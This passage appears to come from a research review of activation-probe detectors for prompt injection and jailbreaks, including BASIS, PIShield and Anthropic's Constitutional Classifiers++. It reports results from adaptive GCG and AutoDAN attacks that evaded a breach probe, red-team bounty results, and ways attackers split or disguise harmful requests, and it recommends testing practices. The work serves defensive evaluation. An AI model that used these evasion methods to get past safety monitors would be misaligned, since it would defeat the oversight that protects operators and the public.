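where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Suppose a head puts 0.5 of its attention on template tokens, 0.4 on an instruction to classify a film review and 0.1 on the review. Then ρ is 0.8. If a planted instruction in the review changes the last two numbers to 0.2 and 0.3, ρ falls to 0.4.

Two linear probes take the value of ρ from every head in every layer as input. The existence probe estimates whether the data contain a planted instruction, and the breach probe estimates whether the model will follow it. BASIS rejects a prompt only if both scores are above their thresholds. Models often finish the real task without following a planted instruction, so a detector that blocks every injection also blocks work the model would have done correctly.

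The probes have to be trained for each model and task. On Qwen3-8B, the existence probe uses about 10 attention heads, while the breach probe typically uses 100 to 300.

In static tests on six models and four tasks, the existence probe had an AUROC of 1.000 on every model. Predicting whether the model would obey an injection was harder. For sentiment classification on Qwen3-8B, BASIS rejected 0% to 12.4% of the injections that the model would have resisted, depending on the wording of the operator's prompt. Other detectors rejected 86% to 100% of them. At most 3.8% of all attacks both got past BASIS and made the model obey. For translation on Qwen3-32B, BASIS rejected 22% to 38% of the injections that the model would have resisted, and 6% to 19% of all attacks got through.

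### The attacks on BASIS

For the adaptive test, Qin and colleagues gave the attacker access to the model and the probes' scores. They adapted GCG and AutoDAN to search for injections that the model would obey but one of the two probes would miss. The test covered one model (Qwen3-8B), one task (sentiment classification) and one moderately strong operator prompt.

| Attack | Number of attacks | Model obeyed | BASIS caught, of those obeyed | Got through, of all attacks |
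|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static mixture | 500 | 10% | 94.0% | 0.6% |
| GCG against the breach probe | 50 | 90% | 73.3% | 24.0% |
| AutoDAN against the breach probe | 50 | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| GCG against the existence probe | 50 | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| AutoDAN against the existence probe | 50 | 98% | 100% | 0% |

The success rate rose from 0.6% to 24% because GCG made the model obey far more often and made BASIS miss more of the attacks that worked. Most of the increase comes from evading the probe, since the success rate would have been 5.4% if BASIS had still caught 94% of those attacks.

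The 24% also understates the danger from this attacker, who can run the model and see the scores, and so can test every injection privately and submit only the ones that pass. On these figures, about one search in four would produce a usable attack, and the failed searches would use up only computing time.

The three zeros are weaker evidence than they look. As with SafeSwitch, an attacker has to fool only one of the two probes, so the relevant result is GCG's against the breach probe. Fifty straight failures are also consistent with a true success rate of up to about 6%. Qin and colleagues don't report how many steps each search ran, so a longer search might have done better.

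An attack succeeded in this test if it got the model to output a set phrase, such as a film quotation. An attack that has to make an agent send a private file might be harder or easier to hide from the probes. Like StruQ, BASIS needs the operator to mark which text is untrusted, so it can't be used directly against jailbreaks.

### Signals that respond to successful attacks

The existence probe, which was perfect at finding injections, was poor at predicting which ones the model would obey. Its AUROC for that was 0.707, compared with 0.953 for the breach probe. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, published in October 2026, looked for the same difference in five other internal signals:

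- PIShield, a linear probe on the last prompt token, trained to distinguish injected prompts from clean ones
- Attention Tracker, which measures how far the last prompt token's attention moves away from the trusted instruction
- Dong and colleagues' probe, which reads the hidden state just before the reply
- a role probe, which measures how much the untrusted text resembles a system message inside the model
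- J-lens, which translates hidden states into words the model may be about to use, and here looks for words related to attacks

The researchers ran 2,000 injections on each of two models and compared them with 1,000 harmless prompts in the same layout. Qwen3.6-35B followed 800 injections and Gemma-4-26B followed 569. The table gives the AUROC for each group against the harmless prompts.

| Signal | Qwen, obeyed | Qwen, resisted | Gemma, obeyed | Gemma, resisted |
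|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention Tracker | 0.949 | 0.691 | 0.887 | 0.636 |
| Dong and colleagues' probe | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.855 | 0.615 |
| Role probe | 0.822 | 0.631 | 0.802 | 0.757 |
| PIShield | 0.637 | 0.898 | 0.821 | 0.980 |
| J-lens | 0.753 | 0.850 | 0.519 | 0.788 |

PIShield and J-lens were worse at detecting the attacks that succeeded. On Qwen, PIShield's AUROC was 0.793 overall but close to chance on successful injections. A likely reason is that blatant injections are easy for both the detector and the model to recognize, so the model resists them.

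PIShield and the probe from Dong and colleagues both read a hidden state at the end of the prompt but show opposite patterns, so the readout position alone doesn't determine which attacks a probe will catch. Dong and colleagues' probe had an overall AUROC of 0.836 on Qwen and 0.683 on Gemma here, worse than in its original tests. Part of that drop may come from changes the researchers made so that all five methods could use the same prompts.

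To make the test harder, the researchers replaced 53 failed injections for Qwen and 234 for Gemma with reworded versions that succeeded. But the attackers never saw a detector's score, so the test was still static for all five signals. Attention Tracker might lose its lead against an attacker who tries to keep the model's attention looking normal, because BASIS uses a similar signal and GCG lowered BASIS's recall by about 20 percentage points.

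The reworded injections also make up 41% of the successful attacks, so a detector's result on Gemma may partly reflect how it responds to one style of wording. On Qwen they make up only 7%, and the same three signals still did better on successful attacks.

### Every token, every layer and a second classifier

The system in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, which Anthropic published in January 2026, doesn't depend on a single reading. It works in three stages:

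1. A linear probe combines the hidden states from all of Claude's layers at each token and keeps a running average of the scores.
2. If the average exceeds a threshold, a second model, fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, judges the request and the reply together.
3. The software adds 0.55 times the probe's score to 0.45 times the second model's score and refuses if the total is too high.

During training, the probe's score at token t is the average over the last 16 tokens:

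z̄(t) = (1/16) × Σ [w·h(t−k) + b], for k = 0 to 15

Here h contains the states from every layer. Each training label applies to a whole exchange, but a harmful reply may begin with harmless sentences. To avoid teaching the probe that those sentences are harmful, training weights each token in proportion to exp(z̄(t)). If three tokens have average scores of 3, 0 and −3, they get about 95%, 5% and 0.2% of the weight. This weighting also heavily penalizes a confident false alarm in a harmless exchange.

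Anthropic tested these choices on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming, in which people try to break a system's defences. With thresholds set to refuse 0.1% of ordinary conversations, attacks succeeded about 1.4% of the time against a probe using all layers, and more often against every version with fewer layers. Removing either the averaging or the weighted training raised the attack success rate, and removing both raised it most. Windows much shorter or longer than 16 tokens also did worse.

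Combining the probe with the Haiku classifier worked better than using either alone. Their errors overlapped less than those of two separate classifiers, which suggests that hidden states contain some evidence that is hard to get from the text. The test was static, though, and Anthropic chose the mixing proportions that worked best on the test data.

The second model reads the whole exchange because Anthropic's previous system, which judged requests and replies separately, had two weaknesses. Attackers split a harmful request into pieces and scattered them through harmless material, or had the model replace revealing words in its answer with innocent ones. Such disguises can make the answer less useful. Two such attacks cut Claude Opus 4's accuracy on difficult science questions from 74.2% to 32.3% in one case and 49% in the other.

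### Red-teaming Anthropic's system

Anthropic offered red-teamers up to $35,000 to get answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of them, each with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. The table compares four versions of the system, where "cost" means computing overhead relative to the oldest version.

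| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 1,000 attempts | Cost | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 | 100% | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0089 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 0.0051 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

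The clearest result is the reduction in computation. A probe on all layers of a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 operations per token, while even a separate 4-billion-parameter model needs about 8 billion operations. The probe sent 5.5% of real traffic to the second model, and the combined system refused only 0.05%. At the same low threshold, the probe alone would have refused the full 5.5%.

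The evidence for better security is less certain, because each test found few vulnerabilities. If the version with the probe were as vulnerable as the one before it, red-teamers would still have found one vulnerability or none about half the time. Even at the oldest version's rate, that would happen about 12% of the time. Anthropic also changed the protected model between some tests and replaced half the questions before the last two tests.

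No red-teamer in the final test found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that got sufficiently detailed answers to all eight questions. Participants in the bounty program didn't find any for the third version either, but experts outside the program later did, with considerable effort and automated tools.

These red-teamers had more than 1,700 hours and a financial incentive, but they reached the model through Anthropic's service. The attacker in the BASIS test had access to the model's internals but made only 50 attacks per condition. We can't predict from either system's result how it would do under the other test.

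In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) built a newer probe for the company Reflection AI. It scores every token while keeping a summary of the conversation so far. They replayed attacks that the security company Gray Swan had adapted to Reflection AI's model. The estimated success rate fell from 8.27% to 0.56%, counting an attack as blocked if the probe flagged it by the end of the reply. The attacks were recorded, so the attackers could not adjust to the probe. Gray Swan had also supplied scenarios for the training data, which may have made its attacks easier to recognize.

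### A withdrawn result

In November 2026, Mitra declared results from *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* unsupported, including tests of attacks aimed at the probe. The old figures are still in the paper's abstract and tables, so readers could easily take them as current evidence.

Mitra argues on theoretical grounds, independent of the experiments, that a check which accepts any hidden state inside a "harmless" region at one layer will accept an attack whose state lies in that region. This is nearly true by definition, and it doesn't show whether an attacker can find text that produces such a state.

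### What a sound test would include

A sound test of a fixed-token check would start by stating what the attacker knows. Running the same test with several attackers would also show which secrets are worth keeping:

| Attacker has | What the result would show |
|---|---|
| Model weights, trigger token and the probe's scores | How the check holds up in the worst case |
| Weights and token, but only a home-made substitute for the probe | How much it helps to hide the probe |
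| Weights and a substitute probe on a different token | How much it also helps to hide the token |
| Only the service's replies and refusals | The risk from an ordinary customer |

To test a detector against an attacker who targets it, the attack has to target the check that the operator will actually use. *What the Model Cannot See* bases this conclusion on an attack that failed after targeting a stand-in for the detector's measurement.

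The attack budget should include search steps, queries, computing time and hours of human work. Reporting the success rate at several budgets is more informative than reporting only the final rate. If the rate is still climbing when the search stops, the final figure is only a lower bound. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of attacks succeed, a tester needs about 300 independent attempts without a success.

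The main result should be the share of attacks that both pass the check and produce a harmful answer. If 90 of 200 attacks evade the probe and 70 get a harmful answer when the probe is off, but only 20 do both, the risk is 10%, and reporting 45% or 35% would exaggerate it. A judge should compare the answers with those of an unprotected model, as Anthropic did, because changes that get an attack past the probe may also ruin the answer.

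Testers should set the threshold on harmless traffic before the attacks begin and keep it fixed. The harmless set needs ordinary conversations, innocent questions that sound alarming, and innocent requests inside the same jailbreak templates as the harmful ones. Doda's test lacked this last control. If the software checks a reply many times, testers should measure the false-positive rate for the whole reply.

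Tests should include kinds of attack that the developers didn't use to train the probe or choose its layer, token or threshold. New wording for a familiar template is not enough. Testers should also attack the complete service, including the software that applies the chat template and locates the trigger token. Anthropic found during red-teaming that bugs in the surrounding software could work as jailbreaks even when the classifier was sound.
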